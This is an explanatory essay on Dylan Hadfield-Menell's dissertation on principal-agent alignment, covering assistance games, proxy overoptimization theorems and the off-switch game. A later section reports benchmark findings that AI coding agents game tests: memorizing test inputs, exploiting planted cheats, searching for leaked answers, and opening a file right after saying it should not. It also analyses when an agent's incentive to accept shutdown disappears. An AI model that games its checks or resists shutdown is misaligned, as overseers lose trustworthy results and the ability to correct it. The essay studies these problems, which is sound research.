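# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dissertation "The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence"

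## What the dissertation argues and what it takes from economics

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the doctoral dissertation that computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. It concerns what happens when people give a machine a goal that leaves out some of what they care about. Economists know a similar difficulty between people as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, hands a task to an agent, such as an employee, who may then act against the principal's interests. Hadfield-Menell applies these terms to AI. The principal, written H for human, is the person on whose behalf a machine acts, and the agent, written R for robot, is the machine.

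He begins by separating two ways AI systems go wrong. Sometimes a system is not good enough at its task, as when a car's driver-assistance software causes a fatal crash, and better engineering helps. In other cases the system does very well at the task its designers set. Recommendation systems that maximize engagement, for example, have promoted polarizing and addictive content because it is engaging. More capable systems would make this second kind of failure worse, because people will give them more consequential work and the systems will be better at exploiting the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

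The dissertation defends three claims about such failures:

1. An incomplete or incorrect objective creates a conflict between the agent and the principal it is supposed to serve.
2. Designers can reduce the conflict by building agents that are uncertain about the principal's true goal and respond to that uncertainty.
3. The whole problem is a cooperative "assistance game", in which human and machine share the human's goal but the machine does not know it. The human can act strategically in this game, for instance by teaching, so its solutions differ from those of methods that only watch a person and infer what they want. Some of these solutions fail badly if the human's strategy is not the one the machine expects.

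A reader could accept the diagnosis in the first claim but doubt the remedy in the second, as several of the critics below roughly do.

Most of the text reworks papers that Hadfield-Menell had already written with others:

- Chapter 3, on misalignment, draws on *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), whose lead author was Smitha Milli, and on a paper with Simon Zhuang about objectives that omit things the principal values.
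- Chapter 4, on uncertainty, adapts *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) and work with Ellis Ratner and Dragan on designing objectives one environment at a time. It also presents inverse reward design, a method for inferring the true goal from a flawed statement of it. Hadfield-Menell had published that method in 2017, though his acknowledgments leave the paper out of their list of adapted work.
- Chapter 5, on teaching, builds on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) and on a 2018 paper, with Dhruv Malik as lead author, about solving such games faster.
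- Chapter 6, on robustness, comes from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), with Lawrence Chan as lead author, which studies a principal who is still finding out what they like.
- The comparison with economics in Chapter 7 comes largely from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018). Gillian Hadfield, the co-author, is a scholar of law and economics.

### The coffee-making robot

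An imaginary drink-making robot illustrates all of this. Each morning a person, H, picks a drink from a menu and the robot, R, makes it. H has not had coffee yet and sometimes picks badly, so if R watches for long enough, it can learn to correct the mistakes and serve H better than it would by following H's orders.

Now suppose H is keeping to a weekly calorie budget. H usually prefers rich drinks but orders a lighter one in weeks when other food has used up the budget. R doesn't model the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes and eventually makes only rich drinks, which defeats H's plan.

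In one of Hadfield-Menell's variations on the story, H writes down a ranking of drinks, and R, which now also buys the beans and equipment, finds a black market whose producers damage the environment. The ranking doesn't penalize this damage, so R buys there, and H ends up worse off despite the slightly better coffee. H had tested the ranking only with legal suppliers, so a cautious robot has reason to doubt that it applies to illegal ones. In another variation, H is using the machine for the first time and can either order a drink or spend five minutes explaining their tastes. Explaining is worthwhile only if H takes into account what R will do with the information later.

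### The decision theory behind the argument

At each moment the world is in some state s, an actor takes an action a, and the two together fix the probabilities of the next state. A utility function U(s, a) scores how good this is for the principal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximizes the expected sum of utility over time, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later utility count for less. The long-run value of an action, its Q-value, is the utility it brings at once plus the discounted value of what follows:

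Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state under the best policy)

If the agent knew U, it would face only a computational problem. Hadfield-Menell's agents do not know U, and he represents their ignorance with a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting over time when part of the state is hidden. The actor receives observations that depend on the hidden part and maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be. A classic result shows that the actor can act optimally using this belief alone, without the rest of its history. Hadfield-Menell places the principal's goal, written θ, in the hidden part of the state. The coffee robot can see the beans and the cups but not H's tastes, which it has to infer from H's orders. POMDPs are far harder to solve exactly than problems with a fully visible state, for which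 efficient methods exist.

Working back from behavior to goals is called inverse reinforcement learning. It needs an assumption about how goals produce behavior. With enough data an agent can learn how the physical world works, Hadfield-Menell notes, but no quantity of data will reveal a goal without such an assumption, because many goals are consistent with the same actions. Much of the dissertation assumes a noisily rational human, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

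P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection.

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose β = 1 and R assigns equal probability to H valuing a latte one unit more than an espresso and one unit less. Under the formula, H then orders the preferred drink 73 percent of the time. One latte order raises R's probability that H prefers lattes from 50 to 73 percent, and three in a row raise it to 95 percent. If β were 0, the orders would leave that probability at 50 percent.

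The same formula explains the problem with the calorie budget. A noisily rational person sometimes errs, so under the model, any order that doesn't fit the goals R considers can be attributed to error. When none of those goals involves calories, error is the only available explanation.

### Why contracts have gaps

In the standard economic model, the principal and the agent want different things. The agent may also take actions that the principal does not observe (moral hazard) or know things beforehand that the principal does not (adverse selection). A complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, would align the two parties perfectly.

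In practice people can hardly ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, yet it is silent on what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or if the peas arrive rotten. They match the reasons that economists give for such gaps with reasons why designers misstate a machine's objective:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why objectives are incomplete |
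|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, and side effects follow |
| Careful drafting costs time and money | So does careful engineering |
| Courts cannot verify some facts, or nobody can describe them clearly | No known method can make a machine learn some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Designers expect to revise the objective |
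| The parties leave disputes to a third party | Designers could do the same |

They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, designers should ask what kind of agent does well with an imperfect objective rather than try harder to write a perfect one.

Economists have also studied how imperfect incentives affect people. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" collected cases from many social settings. Hadfield-Menell illustrates the idea with universities, which reward grades while society hopes for knowledge. The result is organized cheating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication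 to drill whatever the tests covered. The paper shows how the opponents can be right. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest, and a fixed salary may work better.

The dissertation also uses a real example, from Sears auto shops. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) recount in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. Mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops throughout the state, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. The dissertation says the mechanics were paid for "completed repairs", which slightly obscures the problem, since they exploited the scheme by getting customers to agree to the work.

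Baker and colleagues also have a small model that shows how strong an incentive should be when the measure is poor. A worker chooses an effort a, at a personal cost of k·a². The effort produces something worth 1 to the firm with probability a, but the firm cannot prove this in court. It can only pay a bonus b for a measurable sign of success, which appears with probability μa. The worker learns the day's μ before choosing how hard to work. The firm never sees it and knows only how μ is distributed: its average, which is 1, and its variance, written Var(μ). On days when μ is near zero, hard work helps the firm and does not show. On days when μ is large, a little effort inflates the measure. The worker's best effort is μb/2k, and since the firm has to compensate the worker for the cost of effort, its best bonus is

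b = 1 / (1 + Var(μ))

If the measure is perfect, its variance is zero and the firm should pay the full value of 1. If the variance is 1, the firm should pay half as much, and the total surplus also halves.

Halving the bonus works because the worker weighs it against the effort required. An agent that only maximizes a proxy objective, the goal its designers actually gave it, will behave the same way if they halve every score. The advice therefore applies to machines only when something else in the objective competes with the weakened reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for example, that a self-driving car might need a deliberately weak reward for speed so that the much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has some effect. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell describes his model of proxy objectives as an extreme version of the teacher's situation, in which the principal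 can measure some things perfectly and others not at all.

### What fills the gaps

People sign incomplete contracts every day, and most of them work. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell's explanation is that law and custom always supplement a contract between people. They take an example from the AI safety literature, in which designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its objective doesn't include vases. A human worker whose contract also omits vases would walk around it. She might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, and she can work out what it is without asking. The robot lacks this support unless someone builds it in.

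Writing the community's norms into the machine would not solve this, because it would be as hopeless as writing the complete contract. Whether it is all right to break the vase depends on the circumstances. The boxes may hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody minds about a vase, or the patients may believe that breaking this one will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a machine that can predict how a community would judge an action in context, and that counts predicted condemnation against the action. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, since norms belong to groups.

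They offer the proposal as a conjecture, without an algorithm or experiment. The prediction it requires looks much less remote than it did in 2018, because large language models can describe a great many social norms, including what people think about broken vases. Getting a machine to give that prediction weight when it acts is the harder half, because it brings back the original problem of specifying what the machine should pursue. External penalties may not help much either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and lost reputation are hard to transfer to a machine, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

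### Where the analogy strains

Economists take an employee's own desires as given, but on Hadfield-Menell's account, a machine does not start with desires of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in the 2016 paper that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", because designers who could characterize the correct reward function could program it in. If that is right, much of contract theory is irrelevant to AI alignment, since designers do not have to offer a machine incentives to pursue their goals.

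Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the best defense of the analogy. They see employers as having very limited power to change how an agent works. Employers cannot reprogram a worker's dislike of hard work, so they use wages as a workaround. Programmers also use workarounds, because they cannot fully change the architectures they work with. Parents and military leaders, by contrast, do try to instill goals directly. The difference between human and machine agents is then one of degree, and it depends on how much control designers have over what a machine ends up pursuing.

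The claim about information is also most open to objection there. Developers train a neural network by scoring its behavior and adjusting its parameters until the scores are high, rather than by writing a goal into it, and quite different dispositions can earn the same scores. If developers trained the coffee robot in kitchens where the drink people like best always comes in the tallest cup, a robot that selects for taste and a robot that selects for tall cups would receive identical scores, even though the objective, to serve the drink people like best, is correct. The two would behave differently only in a kitchen where that drink came in a shorter cup. Researchers call the task of getting a trained system to pursue its training objective "inner alignment".

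Travis LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that misalignment can persist under a perfectly specified objective, because the principal cannot observe or interpret what happens inside the system. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment that holds the objective fixed and shows a wrong goal emerging. Korinek and Balwit likewise separate conveying a goal from implementing it. In their example, a developer who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias removes race from the data, but the system infers it from names, addresses and schools. The example shows that a developer with good intentions can still produce a biased system, but the training data were themselves biased, so it does not isolate misalignment under a correctly specified objective either.

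Hadfield-Menell could answer with his discussion of overfitting, in which a system fits the noise in its training data and then does badly on new data. He treats this as an alignment problem. The designers care about performance on new cases, but they can only specify performance on a finite set of examples, and a capable learner exploits the difference. On this reading, the tall-cup robot's objective was incomplete after all, because it consisted of the scoring rule and the kitchens in which the developers applied it.

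The answer rescues the first claim of the thesis, but only by stretching the word "objective" to cover everything that shapes the system. It gives less support to the second claim. Developers would have to train an agent to be uncertain about its principal's goal and to treat human behavior as evidence about that goal. The models in the dissertation assume that developers have succeeded. In the 2016 game, the robot's payoff is the human's reward by definition. If training instead produced a machine with a settled preference for tall cups, the machine would have no reason to ask H anything.

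Another doubt is how much the economic models can predict. The economist Robin Hanson has used them to argue against a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson reads the scenario as implying enormous "agency rents", the gains that agents extract from those they work for, and studies of human agents have found nothing on that scale. But those studies rarely include an agent cleverer than the principal. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract, and small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. They therefore give little evidence either way about a machine that finds a harmful action its designers never thought of.

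The dissertation is less exposed to this criticism than it might seem, because Hadfield-Menell borrows economists' questions but proves results in his own models. These include a principal who overlooks things, which most economic models leave out. One could still object that a model of an unaware principal shows only the harm its author built into it. That would be fair if the model simply assumed the harm, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how general the conditions are under which an incomplete objective leads to a loss.

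### Which principal?

Nearly all of the dissertation concerns one person and one machine. Korinek and Balwit call success in that setting direct alignment, meaning that the system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others. Social alignment also takes account of everyone the system affects. They imagine a developer called Mark whose recommendation model increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, his objective was too narrow and direct alignment has failed, but if he learns of the effect and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed. The same distinction applies to the dissertation's example of the robot that buys black-market coffee beans. Hadfield-Menell counts the environmental damage as a loss because H cares about it, and if H were more callous, the purchase would be perfectly aligned.

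LaCroix goes further and describes misalignment along three axes (objectives, information and principals). He argues that progress on one need not bring progress on the others. A system is always aligned relative to somebody, and he thinks the most consequential failures arise when the people it affects are not those who build it or profit from it. He expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general and reach more people. He therefore sees alignment chiefly as a matter of governance, of deciding who sets the objectives and who can contest them.

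Korinek and Balwit supply part of the reply themselves. If society had a complete and consistent set of preferences and operated the machine itself, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment with society as the principal. Whoever the principal is, a goal must still be conveyed to the machine and carried out, so work on the case of one person remains useful. But society may not have such a set of preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual rankings into a rational social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, which would bind AI systems on questions where people broadly agree and leave the rest to politics.

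Hadfield-Menell does not claim to have solved this. Early on he raises ethical questions about who should define a good objective, and he lists multiple principals among the directions for future work. There he suggests "justifiable AI", systems whose decisions a specified person can predict and adequately justify, so that existing law can hold that person responsible. He also points to a 2020 paper, with Arnaud Fickinger as lead author, on assistance games with several humans. It found ways around some of the negative results of voting theory, provided that a large enough share of each person's reward comes directly from their own actions. People who take no part in the game, such as those who live next to the farm that grows the black-market beans, would not obviously meet that condition.

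## How an incomplete objective leads a capable agent to harm its principal

The dissertation's third chapter presents two models of what goes wrong when a machine does not know everything its principal cares about. In one, the machine takes orders and learns from them, and in the other, it maximizes a proxy objective.

### A robot that takes orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* when a robot should disobey its owner. In each round of their model, the owner, H, orders an action, and the robot, R, sees the order and then chooses an action itself. Every action has features, which are numbers describing it (for a drink, its sweetness or caffeine content), and H's utility is a weighted sum of these numbers. H knows the weights, but R has to infer them from the orders. Hadfield-Menell calls this model a supervision POMDP.

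R's obedience is the probability that it does what H ordered. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra utility that H can expect from R's own choice:

Δ = expected value of [U(R's action) − U(H's order)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so R can improve on H's decisions only by sometimes disobeying. By Theorem 1, R does best if it averages the weights over its belief and picks the best action for that average. On average, this never does worse than blind obedience, since obeying is always an option. By Theorem 2, any estimation method that eventually finds the true weights also reaches the largest possible advantage, and R then obeys only when H's order is the best one available. By Theorem 3, blind obedience is optimal only if H never makes mistakes.

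Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions and ten features. R's advantage climbed toward its maximum as its obedience fell. Less rational people had more to gain in the end, but R learned from them more slowly because their orders were noisier evidence. (The simulated human has a β of 2 in both texts. The paper divides by β where the dissertation multiplies by it, so the two describe people of different reliability.)

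All of this assumes that R has the right model of H, but some errors in the model are harmless. For example, if R uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes H's past orders most probable, a wrong β rescales all the weights equally and doesn't change R's ranking of the actions.

Errors about the features matter much more. In another simulation, the features R could see ranged from just one of the ten true ones to all ten plus ten irrelevant ones. With irrelevant features, R was too obedient after 10 rounds and missed mistakes it could have corrected, but this problem was gone by round 100. With missing features, R overrode H too often from the start, and as with the calorie budget, more data does not fix this. R was still overriding H too often after 100 rounds, sometimes with worse results than if it had simply obeyed.

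In the extreme case, a coffee robot R scores drinks with a weighted sum whose only feature is sweetness, so the best drink must be either the sweetest or the least sweet. On a menu of ten drinks, R will treat an order from the human H for any of the other eight as a mistake, whatever H's reasons for it.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for R to detect that its model is missing features. After a single order, the maximum likelihood estimate nearly always favors the action H just ordered, so if R keeps receiving orders that no goal it can represent would justify, its model is probably missing something. They had R obey for ten rounds while it ran this check, then keep obeying if the check indicated missing features. This improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. R still doesn't learn which feature is missing, so it can only defer to H,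 which makes it as fallible as H. They advise giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience.

### A machine that maximizes a proxy

Obedience is a reasonable fallback only when H can order the right action. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a principal who can only write down a proxy objective and let R pursue it.

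Hadfield-Menell uses the word overoptimization for cases where a machine pursues a proxy so far that true utility falls. The idea is old. Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell observed that people learn to game the measures that governments use in setting policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of university teaching, gave what people now call Goodhart's law its usual wording: "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The maxim leaves open when this happens and how bad it gets, and the model is an attempt to say. It has five parts:

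- The state of the world consists of several attributes, and H's utility rises with each of them.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so R cannot raise all of them forever.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with the attributes it names, but it names only some of them.
- R changes the world gradually and eventually reaches the highest proxy score possible.

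By Theorem 5, if this process converges, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. This is because, if an unnamed attribute were still above its floor, R could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named one. The proxy score would rise, so R could not yet have reached the maximum.

The dissertation's example is a system that recommends content. The principal, H, cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and H's utility is A + B + C + D. Because space and attention are limited, A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. If the proxy includes only A and B, the agent, R, chooses about 7.07 of each and zero of C and D, which lowers H's utility to about 14.1.

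Whether H ends up worse off depends on where the system starts. In an invented example, a chronological feed has A and B at 2, C at 6 and D at 7, for a total of 17. Moving some attention from C and D to A and B helps at first, because A and B are scarce, but by the end H has lost almost 3 units. If the feed had started with 3 of everything, H would have gained, going from 12 to 14.1.

Theorem 6 shows that the losses can be much larger. For any level of utility, however low, R will end up below it if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy names and whatever route R takes. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that give H at least that much form a compact set. This means that if R pushes any attribute far enough in either direction, the result is either impossible or unacceptable to H.

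The proof extends the one for Theorem 5. Even in the state with the highest proxy score among those H would accept, R can raise the score further by shifting a little more from an unnamed attribute to a named one. The state with the highest score overall must therefore be one that H would not accept. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that R can maximize while H's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

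The recommender does not meet the conditions of this theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Their model requires that raising an attribute always uses more resources. The recommender's constraint squares each attribute, so below zero, lowering an attribute uses more resources. R therefore has no reason to take C and D below zero, and the loss in the example is limited.

A small change produces the larger kind. Keep the same utility, but let the resource limit be e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D ≤ 4, and give each attribute a floor of −10. The best state now has every attribute at zero, for a total of zero. No attribute can rise above 1.39, so H's total can stay above a given level only if none of them falls too far, which is what the compactness condition requires. The table shows what happens as R drains C and D to raise A and B:

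| Level of C and of D | Proxy score (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −2 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −18.61 |

With a floor of −100, the last row would show a utility of about −199 and practically the same proxy score.

Diminishing returns explain the pattern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that H gains from it per unit of resources. Theorem 7 shows that the compactness condition holds if some technical conditions are met and each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as R supplies more of it. R then keeps moving resources from attributes where they add a lot to H's utility to attributes where they add very little.

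### Two remedies and their price

One remedy is to have R leave the unnamed attributes alone, which researchers call impact minimization. If those attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the named ones as H does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Theorem 8). In the invented feed, R would hold C at 6 and D at 7 and raise A and B to 2.74 each. The total would rise from 17 to 18.5, short of the possible 20.

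R has to protect things that H never listed, which is difficult. To hold community well-being constant, for example, a system must be able to track it, but the designers left it out of the objective because they could not measure it. Researchers have instead tried penalizing changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

The other remedy is for H to check on R at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch R off. This alone guarantees nothing, because R might destroy a great deal of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, H's best move is to switch R off at once (Theorem 9). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that R is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an unnamed attribute only to spend them on named ones. Under this assumption, if the proxy names the attributes with the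 highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also make H better off (Theorem 10).

In the feed, A and B are the scarcest attributes and therefore the most sensitive, so they are the right ones to include in the proxy at first. Once they catch up with C, optimizing the same proxy starts to do harm and H has to replace it. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this may be why optimization tends to work well in the short term. H also has to update the proxy quickly relative to how fast R changes the world.

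Neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best state, but the two together do (Proposition 2). In each round H names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and R holds everything else fixed. In the feed this takes four rounds:

1. R balances A and D at 5.48 each, and the total rises to 18.95.
2. R balances B and C at 4.47 each, and the total rises to 19.90.
3. R balances A and B at 5 each, and the total rises to 19.95.
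4. R balances C and D at 5 each, and the total reaches 20.

This works because the model limits how many attributes a proxy can include at once but lets H choose any of them. In the first round, H has R optimize community well-being. If nobody can measure that, or if H has never thought of it, the procedure cannot start. H must also know how much each attribute currently matters, and R must not interfere when H changes the proxy. Hadfield-Menell later uses inverse reward design to approximate both remedies under weaker assumptions.

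### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that attributes compete for resources, so the objection that it shows only the harm its author built into it is partly right. Attributes may not always compete. If community well-being attracted advertisers, for example, a system that raised revenue would have some reason to protect it. But the theorem adds something to the assumption, because it shows that choosing a cleverer incomplete proxy would not avoid the loss.

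The size of the loss depends heavily on the floors. Hadfield-Menell thinks of these as limits from outside the system, such as regulation or changes in user behavior. In the table, a floor of −1 would have kept the loss to about 1 unit. People who leave a harmful platform set a floor of this kind, so the theorem's largest losses apply best to systems that people cannot easily leave or regulate.

The harm also depends heavily on R optimizing the proxy completely. By the time C and D have fallen to −2, R has made 90 percent of the possible gain in the proxy, with a loss of 2.75 units. The last 10 percent adds a loss of almost 16 more. A weaker optimizer, or one that stops early, might do little damage with the same proxy. This supports Hadfield-Menell's claim that misspecification becomes more dangerous as systems get better at optimizing, at least if nothing else about them changes.

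The assumption of a fixed proxy is the least realistic of the three for commercial systems, since companies revise their objectives all the time. But revision helps only if somebody notices the harm while it is still small, and slow damage to something nobody measures is easy to miss.

### A theory of limited optimization

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later looked more closely at how far a machine can safely optimize a proxy. They assume that designers choose proxies that work well for ordinary behavior, which they call the base policy, and they require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

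One test case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the optimized cars learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves fast while the cars on the ramps never get anywhere.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

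true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation, but if χ² is 4, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement.

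This suggests penalizing R for entering situations that rarely occur under the base policy. The penalty resembles impact minimization but does not require a list of unnamed attributes. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true reward was about −2,280. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −57,380, whereas the best version of the penalty raised it to −1,150. The gain was much smaller in a simulation of pandemic policy, where the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. The best penalty raised the true reward from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward reached −2.7. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer normally couldn't observe the true reward to choose that strength. The method also misses most good new strategies, since the proxy gives no reliable evidence about them.

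### Evidence from recent systems

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the proxy model. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, along with visible tests that checked each feature separately, and then ran hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user would. The visible tests are the proxy, and the hidden tests stand in for what the developer wants.

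Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap.

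Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, including any part caused by honest failures to make the features work together. A gap also shows only that the proxy overstates how good the program is, not that true utility falls as the proxy rises, which is the overoptimization the theorems describe.

More capable models had smaller gaps, which seems to count against the prediction that capability makes misspecification worse. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found results closer to the prediction in *CheatBench*. They gave agents difficult tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the coordinates of a photograph the agent was supposed to locate by eye. Overall cheating scores for nine current agents ran from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these opportunities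 than several newer models did, and took fewer of those they found. But Claude Opus 5.5's low score suggests that cheating does not simply increase with capability. A low score also shows only that an agent passed up these particular opportunities.

Some of this behavior does not look like ignorance of what the principal wants. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file with its next command. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In the proxy model, H can fix an omission by naming the missing attribute, but naming it in the instructions to a trained language model may not be enough, because training has already shaped what the model tends to pursue.

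Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, attributes such behavior to training environments that leak the answers. Gui tested coding models in environments where no answer could leak, and nearly all of them still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the rest of the file system. This is consistent with training having rewarded the habit, but testing finished models cannot show where the habit came from. Phan and colleagues cite more direct support from controlled training studies, where rewarding models for simple forms of gaming led them to tamper with their own rewards.

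## How uncertainty about the goal gives an agent reason to accept supervision

Checking on an agent and changing its proxy objective works only if the agent allows it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it usually can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In the dissertation's fourth chapter, Hadfield-Menell argues that an agent can have reason to allow supervision if it works for a principal whose goal it does not fully know. He then develops a method for making an agent appropriately uncertain about the objective its designers wrote.

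### The off-switch game

The argument rests on a small model from *The Off-Switch Game*. R has thought of an action whose utility to H is θ. H knows θ, but R has only a belief about it. R can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing H, which yields θ
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which H either allows it (θ) or switches R off (0)

Let π(θ) be the probability that H allows an action worth θ. Waiting is then worth E[π(θ)θ], where E is the average over R's belief. If R decided alone, it would act when E[θ] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, so its best alternative is worth max(E[θ], 0). The difference is R's incentive to accept supervision:

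gain from waiting = E[π(θ)θ] − max(E[θ], 0)

Theorem 11 assumes that H is rational and allows the action exactly when θ is at least zero. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with a payoff of zero, so it is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better if R thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for H, even if R is confident that it is good. The result depends on H's choice carrying information about θ. If the off switch triggered at random, R would never gain by waiting.

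Suppose R thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A perfectly rational H would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 1.2, which is 0.4 more than acting at once.

If H makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, and R prefers to act. The break-even error rate is 25 percent, and it falls as R becomes more confident that the action is good. If R were 95 percent sure, it would stop asking once H's error rate passed 2.6 percent. The model also assigns no penalty to using H's attention. If that penalty were more than 0.4, R would act without asking even if H never made mistakes.

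Theorem 12 covers a noisily rational H, who errs more often when little is at stake. It assumes that R's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(θ)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(θ) is the rate at which H becomes more likely to allow the action as the action gets better, and a correction means that H overrides what R would otherwise have done. The first term is what R gains because corrections are not random, and it grows with R's uncertainty. The second term is what R would expect to lose if corrections were random. For example, if μ and β are both 1, R loses about 0.13 by waiting when σ is 1 but gains about 0.60 when σ is 3.

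Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers can't solve the problem by making R as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that R was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made R less useful, and the loss was larger when R had more actions to choose from.

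### When the incentive disappears

Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the guarantee in Theorem 11 needs strong assumptions. R must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and have perfect access to H's preferences.

His main example is an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Machines can mishear people, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves, so such an error rate is quite plausible.

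Theorem 12 already allows for human error, so the example doesn't contradict the dissertation. The user also loses little if the assistant's beliefs are sound, because asking was worth only 0.5. The problem arises when those beliefs are unsound. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying H's goal correctly, but as Neth points out, they now have to get R's initial beliefs about that goal right, which is presumably just as hard.

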